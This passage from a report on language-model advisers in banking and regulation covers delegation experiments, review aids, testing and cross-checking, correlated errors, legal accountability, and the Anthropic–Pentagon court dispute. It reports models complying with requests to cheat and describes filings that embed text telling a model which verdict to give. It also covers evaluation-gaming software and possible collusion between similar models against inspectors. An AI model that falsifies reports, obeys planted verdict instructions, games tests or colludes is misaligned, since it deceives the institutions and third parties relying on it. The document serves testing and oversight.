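| **Rules** | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| **Examples** | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| **Goal** | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

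In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" is plainly a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the machine should earn it.

Suppose a bank wants to use a model to clear a backlog of supplier reviews. If an officer writes the rule "count a closure on the next working day as on time" in the prompt, a colleague can read it and challenge it. The choice is harder to see if the officer instead gives the model ten old reviews to imitate, several of which excused late closures without saying so. If the officer only sets the goal "resolve as many findings as possible", the model may start excusing late closures without any written instruction to do so.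 The bank could reduce these risks by requiring officers to state the method along with the goal, and by checking example files before a model learns from them.

The dial did not control a language model, so the 15% figure may not apply to an officer who types a request. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with rules. In this task, people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked human agents.

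The models, however, complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, although they lost money by refusing. At these rates, if ten officers at a bank each asked for a falsified report, human assistants would produce three or four, and the models six to ten.

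When Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions, a general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best at the end of the user's request, not in the standing instructions. A bank would therefore do better to attach "never record a late closure as on time" to each request than to put a statement of values in the system's settings, but someone would have to write such a ban for every rule. Current models may refuse more often than the ones tested, which are now old. But newer models are not necessarily easier to restrain, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings.

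### What helps people review advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It also gives the institution the first estimate needed to calculate the weight on advice. But an officer who must first decide unaided saves little time, so a bank might require this only for high-risk suppliers or a random sample of files. It could also make matters worse among staff who already reject too much good advice, as the caseworkers did, because they may be reluctant to change a view once they have recorded it.

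Explanations have mixed effects. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's free-form reasons made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that direct people to the evidence can reduce this effect, as long as checking the evidence takes less work than doing the task. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. For the payroll file, a link to the two late entries in the log is probably more useful than three paragraphs on why they matter.

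Warnings and confidence scores have less support. Gosciak and colleagues cite limited evidence that warnings about a model's limitations work, and note that the warnings can also reduce trust in correct advice. Confidence scores may raise trust without raising accuracy if people and models tend to be wrong about the same questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably. A bank could ask officers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the advice, so that both take the same effort.

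The court experiment gives an idea of how long review takes, although neither Worledge and colleagues nor Gosciak and colleagues varied the time allowed. The assisted students spent about 37 seconds on each of seven requirements, or a little over four minutes per case file, and the files averaged 55 pages. An officer with 200 files a day has about half that time for each, and the payroll supplier's file is far longer than 55 pages.

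The caseworkers' years in the job were only weakly related to their accuracy. Training on a model's typical errors might help more than experience, but someone has to know what those errors are. US lawyers have instructions to review AI-assisted filings carefully, after more than 1,500 court cases involving material invented by AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that lawyers cannot judge how much to rely on these tools without evidence on how often the tools fail, how badly, and how easily a reader can notice. It also argues that existing research barely covers any of this.

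Relying on advice may also affect what staff learn. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people given fluent AI assistance had a strong sense that they understood but learned the least. The finding concerns acquiring knowledge, so it does not show that experienced staff lose skills they already have. It matters most for junior officers, because someone who learns compliance mainly by approving a model's verdicts may not know enough to recognise a wrong one.

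## How an adviser can be tested and cross-checked

Reviewers miss some wrong verdicts, so an institution also needs to test the adviser itself. The bank in the payroll example, or an outside auditor acting under a legal duty, could run five tests.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Past cases with known answers** | How often the adviser is wrong, and in which direction | Mistakes that the past decisions also contain |
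| **Paired cases** | Verdicts that depend on an irrelevant detail or ignore a relevant one | Errors that affect both cases in a pair |
| **Fact check before the recommendation** | Wrong dates, counts and citations | Missing facts, and verdicts that don't follow from the facts |
| **Repetition after every update** | Cases that only the new version gets wrong | Faults that the test cases never covered |
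| **Sampling of live advice** | Errors on current files, including new kinds of case | Rare errors, and cases where the truth never comes out |

### Past cases with known answers

The bank starts with closed files whose true outcome it knows from more reliable evidence than the original paperwork, such as an on-site inspection or a court ruling. Staff remove the outcome and everything written after the decision. They then run each file through the whole advisory layer, including the search program, and count wrong passes and wrong flags separately. Unpublished files work best, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

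A test should require the kind of answer that staff will use. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models that had no internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only 53% of the numbered legal provisions the models cited were right. The models ranked almost identically on the two formats. A bank could therefore use cheap multiple-choice questions to choose a model, but not to predict how often that model's memos will contain mistakes. An adviser that can search the bank's own rules would probably cite provisions more accurately.

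Written answers also need a grader, and a model is a risky choice. In the Colombian study, a grading model rated 9% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while human experts rated 42% as useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a grading model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would also have made. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared answers written to meet a criterion with answers written to violate it, and the grader reversed its verdict in only 38% of 493 pairs. Staff should therefore grade at least a random sample of the results themselves.

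### How many cases are enough

An adviser that is wrong 1% of the time will get through 300 random cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.99 to the 300th power). As a rule of thumb, if an adviser makes no errors in *n* random cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

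The rule holds only for cases that staff draw at random from the work the adviser will do. It is also of little use for estimating the share of breaches the adviser misses, because breaches are rare. If 2% of files contain a breach, 300 random files include about six. An adviser that catches all six could still miss up to 39% of breaches. The bank therefore needs a separate set of files with known breaches. If the adviser misses none in a set of 60, that limit falls to about 5%.

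### Paired cases

Staff can test an adviser for bias by changing one irrelevant detail in a file and comparing the verdicts. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on Trial* with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They created 177,100 versions by changing details such as the defendant's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial, then asked models to sentence the defendant. On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of the documents, even at temperature zero.

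The researchers left out cases in which the law makes the detail relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. A bank would have to do the same. A supplier's country is irrelevant to whether it closed accounts on time, but may determine which sanctions rules apply. The bank could also vary the supplier's name, the language of the prompt, and whether the person asking says that the supplier looks fine. It could also test whether stating losses in euros or millions of euros makes a difference, since changes of scale altered models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

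Some verdicts change by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. The bank should therefore also run the unchanged files a second time. If this changes 8 verdicts out of 200, while changing the supplier's country changes 20, about 12 of those 20 changes are probably due to the country. The adviser is biased against the new country if 17 of the 20 verdicts became harsher, but only unstable if 10 became harsher and 10 milder.

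Hu and colleagues found that the more accurate models were also more biased. This is likely because real judgments contain similar biases, so a model that reproduces them looks accurate. An adviser could therefore do well on past cases because it repeats the institution's old prejudices, and only the paired test would reveal this.

An adviser that answered "met" to everything would pass every test of this kind, so the bank also needs pairs in which the verdict should change, such as a log with two late closures and one with none. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on Chinese criminal law. GPT-5.2 scored 74% for changing its answer when a material fact changed. When the researchers added misleading but legally irrelevant material, its list of applicable statutes stayed the same only 6% of the time. That is a harsh measure, because one extra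 statute counts as a change and the researchers chose the material to mislead.

### Checking the facts first

The bank can split the adviser's job into listing the facts and making a recommendation. A model first lists the facts with page numbers: 41 departures, 39 accounts closed within a day, two closed after a weekend, and no entries after October. An officer or an ordinary program checks this list against the log before anyone sees a recommendation, since an officer who has already read that the requirement was "met" may check less carefully. To catch missing facts, the officer needs an independent source, such as the supplier's own count of departures.

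An adviser can produce a correct list without basing its verdict on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested six small open models on legal cases by altering the precedents behind their reasoning. The verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. The bank could run a similar test by changing "two late closures" to "none" in the list and checking whether the verdict changes.

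In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen and colleagues use a logic program instead of a language model for the final step. One model extracts facts for the prosecution and another for the defence, with a supporting passage for each fact, and the program then checks which statutes apply. This raised the score for appropriate changes from 74% to 84%, and the share of answers that stayed the same despite misleading material from 6% to 26%. It cost about eight US cents per case. Half of the attempts to mislead the system still succeeded. A logic program can also apply a 24-hour limit much more easily than a duty to take "appropriate" measures.

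### Updates and live advice

The bank should repeat its tests whenever the model, the standing instructions, the search program or the source documents change. It learns most by comparing the old and new versions case by case. Suppose that on 400 past cases the new version corrects 12 old errors and makes 4 new ones. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The four new errors are also worth checking, because they may all concern the same exception. If staff adjust the prompt until the adviser passes, they need fresh cases for the final test.

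For live advice, the bank draws a random sample that includes files the adviser passed, and an officer judges each one without seeing the adviser's verdict. This is slow, so it can cover only a small share of the work.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe a check that needs no known answers. The bank could ask the adviser, in separate sessions, whether the supplier closed every account within 24 hours and whether it left at least one open for longer. Exactly one of these is true, so an adviser that answers "yes" to both has made an error. The check cannot detect an adviser that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other. When the researchers applied the check to pairs of models on three sets of questions, they could prove that at least 2% to 11% of the claims both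 models accepted were false. The true share was between 8% and 37%.

### Testing advisers in economic games

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose testing AI systems in controlled games before anyone uses them in settings where interests conflict. All three also worked on the study that retrained GPT-4o to be self-interested or Kantian.

An evaluator would choose games that resemble the planned use. A system that handles other people's money would play the trust game, one that sets prices would play a repeated pricing game, and one that allocates public benefits would play a queueing game. The system would play many versions with different payoffs, roles and descriptions. The evaluator would then fit a formula to the system's choices to estimate what it gives weight to, and compare the estimates with those for people. GPT-4o's aversion to being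 better off than the other player was estimated at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, while its aversion to being worse off was close to theirs (0.18 compared with 0.16).

If the developer retrains the system, the evaluator tests it again, including on tasks outside the games. A certificate would cover one model version with specified instructions, tools and uses, and would lapse if any of these changed. The evaluator would need access to the system but not to its code or training data, much as a regulator can stress-test a bank without knowing what every manager believes.

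A developer could cheat by adding software that recognises well-known games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the exact payoffs and descriptions secret until the test, and treating such software as emissions law treats devices that cheat exhaust tests. They also point out that testers can detect the cheating if a system plays "fairly" whatever the payoffs.

### Do games predict advice in real cases?

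The strongest evidence that game scores might predict behaviour on other tasks comes from the retrained models. After Kantian training on games, GPT-4o's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a social bias test rose from 72% to 97%. It did not improve at avoiding invented facts. Training on games can therefore change behaviour elsewhere, but these results do not show that an evaluator could have predicted the new behaviour from the game scores. None of the tasks involved advice on a compliance file.

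*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects fifteen comparisons of models with people, and finds that models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions. This suggests that models behave somewhat consistently across games, but it doesn't show that they would behave the same way in real cases. Even people's behaviour in games depends on details of the design. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could give money to a stranger became less generous once the rules also let them take some. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled what a model's behaviour in such a game is evidence of. The AI race studies add to this doubt, because changing the persona was enough to reverse most models' play.

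A direct test would have 20 models play the games and advise on the same 200 closed files. If the models that ignored payoffs also gave the worst advice, the games would have predictive value. None of these works made that comparison. For now, a poor result in a game is a good reason to look for the same fault in real files, but a model that does well still needs to be tested on past cases.

### Second opinions

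An institution can also ask a second adviser. Suppose that each adviser is wrong with probability *e*, and that *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fall on the same cases. Both advisers are then wrong with probability *e*² + *r*·*e*(1 − *e*). The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For two advisers that give yes-or-no verdicts and are each wrong 10% of the time:

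| Correlation | Both wrong | Advisers disagree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| **0.25** | 3.25% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| **0.5** | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| **1** | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Correlated errors make the advisers agree more often, so the arrangement looks better as it becomes less useful.

Correlations between different models' answers are well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of about 0.25 across 15 open models. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Colombian study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

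Choosing a second adviser from a different developer helps only a little. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts. Under the formula, a small difference in error rates can outweigh this drop in correlation. At an error rate of 10%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 7% lowers it to 2.8%.

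Adding more advisers also has limited value, because models often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent models (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Manrique and colleagues found the same pattern in law, where answers are more settled. A majority vote of their 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best model alone, although at least one model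 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A vote among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2.3%. Because low correlations between pairs can be misleading, an institution planning to rely on a panel should count how often all the models fail together on past cases.

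The advisers should at least work separately. If both read the same dozen retrieved passages, neither can detect that the search program left out the log. A better second opinion may come from a different method, such as running a short program to compare the dates in the log or having an officer phone the supplier.

### When many institutions rely on a few models

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the simulation does not show that all of them were wrongly excluded. The researchers also cite theoretical work suggesting that shared screening could help applicants on average, because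 those with several offers can choose between them. But if banks used language models to check suppliers, a firm that wrongly failed one bank's check would similarly struggle to find another bank that reached a different verdict.

Mistaken approvals are a problem for the whole financial system. Suppose 50 banks check the same unsafe supplier, and each has a 10% chance of missing the fault. On average five banks miss it, whether or not they share a model. If their advisers err independently, the chance that all 50 miss it is practically zero. If they share a model that always gives them the same verdict, that chance is 10%, and a single leak at the supplier could then hit every bank. A regulator that uses the same model would probably miss the fault too.

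### When both sides use one model

Sharing a model may also change how the parties treat each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (August 2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, with and without being told how similar they were to the other player. Without this information, eight of the nine almost always defected. With it, six never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching by the time the score reached 60% to 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

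Many of the models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. In the earlier example of two firms that can warn each other about security incidents, suppose firm A expects firm B to copy its choice with probability *b* and otherwise stay silent. Sharing is then worth 3*b* − 2(1 − *b*) to A and silence is worth 0, so A should share if *b* is above 40%. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because A's choice does not cause B's.

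A similarity score can also be meaningless. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also overrated their similarity to one another. After reading each other's answers and reasoning on a difficult exam, they judged each other to be highly similar even though their answers often differed.

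A bank and a supplier that negotiate with advice from the same model could benefit if this leads both to share information they would otherwise withhold. But using the same model is weak evidence that they will choose alike, because each side gives it different instructions and files, and people make the final decisions. A supplier could mention the shared model just to win trust. The bank should keep such claims out of the prompt unless it has evidence that they predict the supplier's conduct.

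An inspector has to find what a firm missed or hid, so an inspection could fail if the firm's model and the regulator's model cooperated. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against third parties, although their experiments did not include inspections or models that advise people. The evidence for shared blind spots is stronger. If the firm's model overlooked a gap while preparing the file, the same model may well overlook it again when checking the file for the regulator. A regulator could ask firms which model they used and choose a different one, but changing model family helps little, so it would gain more by checking original records.

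### Documents written for the model

A firm that knows which model its regulator uses can try out a draft on that model before filing it. Much of this is harmless, since clear headings and page references also help human readers. It becomes a problem when new wording improves the verdict without any change in the facts. Suppose a weak control would pass with one wording in five. A firm that tries ten unrelated wordings has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes, and the regulator sees only that one. Tests on old files would not reveal the problem, because nobody wrote those files with the model in mind.

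A cruder method is to include text that tells the model what to conclude. *Cited but Not Consulted* tested this on small open models by adding such text to human rights cases. The models gave the requested verdict 73% to 96% of the time, and the added text changed their verdict in 19% to 41% of cases. The study used only 30 cases per model. Larger models may resist better, but GPT-5.2's trouble with misleading material suggests that size alone does not solve the problem.

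Regulators can use paired cases too. Staff rewrite a sample of filings in plain language without changing the facts, then compare the adviser's verdicts on the two versions. If the originals pass much more often, their wording is affecting the verdicts. Asking firms for logs and test results instead of descriptions leaves less room for persuasive wording, and occasional site visits can catch false records. A regulator can also publish the standard it applies but keep the exact prompt confidential, so that firms know what they must do but find it harder to tailor their filings to the adviser.

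### Filtering advice for manipulation

An adviser may also recommend policies to make others cooperate, such as a campaign that urges firms to report incidents. The most effective campaign might work by frightening or misleading them. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, March 2026) proposes a filter for such policies. Its first stage rejects any policy that uses fear, makes exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceeds a limit on intensity. The second stage scores the remaining policies on the cooperation they are expected to produce, with penalties for manipulation and pressure, and picks the best. The system also weakens the chosen policy and makes its effect fade sooner.

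The researchers tested the filter on 80 simulated agents in a network where a few agents have many connections. They multiplied four scores, each between 0 and 1, to get an overall result:

| | No filter | First stage only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| **Autonomy** | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| **Integrity of information** | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| **Fairness between well-connected and other agents** | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
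| **Overall** | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

Without a filter, the system chose a fear-based policy aimed at the best-connected agents all ten times.

The overall ranking depends heavily on the scoring. The simulation calculates autonomy from how much influence the agents have absorbed, so weakening the messages automatically raises the autonomy score. If cooperation counted three times as much as each of the other scores, having no filter would rank first. The second stage added little, and its advantage over the first stage alone was not statistically significant in five repeated runs.

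All 23 policies that the filter rejected exceeded the intensity limit, so the simulation does not show whether the filter would catch a misleading message that is mild in tone. The candidates also came with their themes and types of claim already specified, whereas a regulator would have to work out whether a claim was misleading. The experiment also does not show that language models tend to propose manipulative campaigns, because the model's own proposals consistently made moral appeals and factual claims. The researchers added the fear-based policies, among others, to test the filter.

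## Who answers for advised decisions

Testing reduces an adviser's errors but does not eliminate them, and the remaining errors often harm someone outside the institution. The officer who signed the decision can blame the institution for choosing the tool. The institution is legally responsible for the decision, but it can say that it relied on the supplier's product. The supplier controls the model, but it usually tells customers in its terms to check the output, so it can blame them for not doing so. The affected person may never learn that a model advised the officer.

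In practice the institution usually has to answer for decisions made on a model's advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small claims ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to avoid because a model has no money or legal standing, and the affected person normally has no contract with the supplier.

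### One wrong refusal

In a hypothetical example, a small money transfer firm applies to a financial regulator for a licence. The rules require its head of compliance to have three years' relevant experience. She has 40 months, 26 with one employer and 14 with another, but the second job appears only in an annex that the search program did not retrieve. The language model adviser counts 26 months and recommends refusal. An officer with 200 files to review that day signs the refusal after two minutes.

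To find the cause, the regulator needs the application as the firm filed it and a full record of the model's input and output. With these, staff can quickly see that the annex never reached the model. If they have only the output, they may conclude that the model cannot count, and replace it while the search program keeps missing annexes. They can't make up for the missing records by asking the model why it recommended refusal. Unless the new prompt includes the old record, the model has no information about what happened and will generate a plausible reason.

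The firm needs reasons that it can check. If the regulator refuses the licence for "insufficient relevant experience", the firm can't tell whether the regulator missed the second job or considered it irrelevant. If the letter gives the count as 26 months, from June 2019 to July 2021, the firm can see that the second job is missing. The regulator can include this detail only if the adviser listed the dates it counted. The firm could correct this error without knowing about the model, but other faults are harder to see from outside. An applicant who does not know that a model compared it with a rival has no reason to ask whether the model favours some countries.

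An appeal works only if the reviewer reads the original application. A reviewer who relies on the adviser's summary, or runs the file through the same search program, will count 26 months again. If the regulator deletes prompts and retrieved passages after six months and hears the appeal after nine, the firm can still win with its own copy of the annex, but the regulator will not be able to find out what went wrong.

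Granting the licence does not repay the firm for lost business, and the same fault may have affected other applicants. Suppose the regulator used the same search settings for 1,200 applications and refused 240. If 30 of the refused firms appeal, the appeals can reveal at most 30 errors. If every record includes the settings, staff can list all 240 refusals and check them for unread annexes. They should check the 960 approvals too, since an annex can contain a reason to refuse, and no firm appeals against a mistaken approval.

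Some US states already require firms to keep data of this kind. According to *State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (2025), the lender Earnest has to document decisions about its automated underwriting models, list the models every year and keep data on each account. The account data would let Earnest find every borrower affected by a faulty rule.

### Which rules cover advice

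The EU AI Act can apply to a system even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. Article 26 requires an institution that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the Act's high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them.

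These duties depend on how the system is used. The Act's list includes hiring, education, credit scoring of individuals, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, but not the licensing of companies or the vetting of suppliers. Article 6(3) can exempt a listed use if the system only does preparatory work or a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. A tool that sorts the documents in a benefits claim might qualify, but one that recommends refusing the claim would be hard to describe as preparatory.

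The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is narrower. It restricts significant decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing. An officer's signature may not be enough to take a decision outside it. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a model's verdict that officers almost always accept, although the court has not ruled on a language model's advice to an institution's own staff.

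The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI, except in national security systems. If an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, the agency must test the system first, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who use it. Where appropriate, the agency must also give affected people access to human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices. An agency avoids these duties if it treats its officer's own judgement as the principal basis. The memorandum also dropped a 2024 requirement that agencies notify people of adverse decisions in which AI played a part.

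Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists officials' judgement as well as technology that replaces it, and it applies to assessments related to a decision as well as to the decision itself. Before using such a system, a federal department must assess its likely impact and publish the result. It must also give clients notice, a meaningful explanation and information about how to challenge the decision, with stricter requirements for systems that have more impact. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

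Applied to the licence refusal, the rules give different results:

| Rule | What brings a use within it | Would it cover the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Presence on the list of high-risk uses | Probably not |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | A solely automated decision about a person | Probably not, since the applicant is a company |
| **US M-25-21** | AI output as a principal basis for a significant decision | Depends on how the agency describes the officer's role |
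| **Canada's directive** | A system that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Probably, if a federal department used it |

Where none of these rules applies, ordinary administrative law may still require reasons and allow an appeal. But it might not require the regulator to disclose the model or keep the retrieved passages.

Banks have separate guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from faulty models or their misuse. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) includes qualitative outputs in its definition of a model in statement SS1/23, so an adviser that answers "met" or "not met" could qualify. The PRA expects the banks covered by the statement to keep an inventory of models, validate them independently, control the risks of suppliers' models and make a senior manager responsible for the overall model risk framework. US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance in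 April 2026, but excluded generative AI from the new version because it is changing so quickly. A US bank may therefore have more specific guidance on a credit-scoring formula than on a language model that advises its compliance department, although its general duty to manage risk covers both.

### What US prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo on how federal prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", and the legal definition behind that term includes systems that make recommendations (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). A company therefore cannot avoid the memo's questions by calling its model an adviser. The memo creates no new legal duties and prescribes no method of record-keeping.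 But prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, so companies have a strong reason to prepare.

The memo leaves criminal liability unchanged. A system's unexpected behaviour is not a crime in itself, and delegating a task to it does not protect the company or its staff. Prosecutors must still show that the people responsible had the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowledge or wilful blindness. Under most statutes, poor controls do not prove that state of mind. Robinson reports that a footnote mentions exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. That exception matters here because anti-money-laundering checks are a common use of AI in finance.

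When assessing internal controls, prosecutors are to examine what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risk. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough alone. This fits the die-roll experiments, where explicit bans worked better than general reminders. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) adds that companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track and reduce risks, what their AI is authorized to do, and how managers learn of and respond to incidents. In the Department of Justice (2026) announcement, Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's AI task force, also encouraged companies to welcome independent testing.

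If a bank's adviser cleared a supplier that turned out to be laundering money, the bank should be able to explain the decision by naming the person who wrote the standing instructions, showing the limits on what the adviser could approve, and producing the results of the adviser's last test. Finding the problem itself, early enough to fix and report it, would count in the bank's favour. Prosecutors may credit a sound programme even when it fails to prevent misconduct.

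In the most demanding part of the memo, prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, and of what the system did. According to Robinson, the memo's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

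The memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test for reasonableness. Under this arrangement, the model's supplier does not store prompts and answers, with some exceptions. Companies often have good reasons to choose it, because a leak at the supplier could expose confidential files. The bank can protect privacy and still preserve evidence by keeping its own secure copy, but privacy law may require it to delete personal data after a time. Robinson points out that nobody yet knows how prosecutors will treat deletions made to comply with such a law.

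The memo adds to guidance from 2024. According to the law firm WSGR, that guidance covers AI that a company uses in its compliance programme and in the rest of its business, including whether controls ensure that the AI is trustworthy and reliable. Prosecutors could therefore examine the adviser both as a possible source of misconduct and as part of the system that should have prevented it.

### The supplier's power over the model

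An institution answers for decisions that depend on a model it usually doesn't control. Two US courts considered this problem in 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

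On 27 August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Undisputed evidence showed that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, or see what users typed. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the department and its cloud companies would test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

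On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work as needed.

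Before the ruling, the appeals court asked how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker thought the technical case for the designation would fail if the judges read the evidence as Lin had. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority instead focused on future versions, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

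Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the statutes. Lin applied one that concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court applied one that refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the broader statute to deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns of uncertainty for contractors, though the trade association had supported Anthropic in the case. On 13 October, Anthropic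 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

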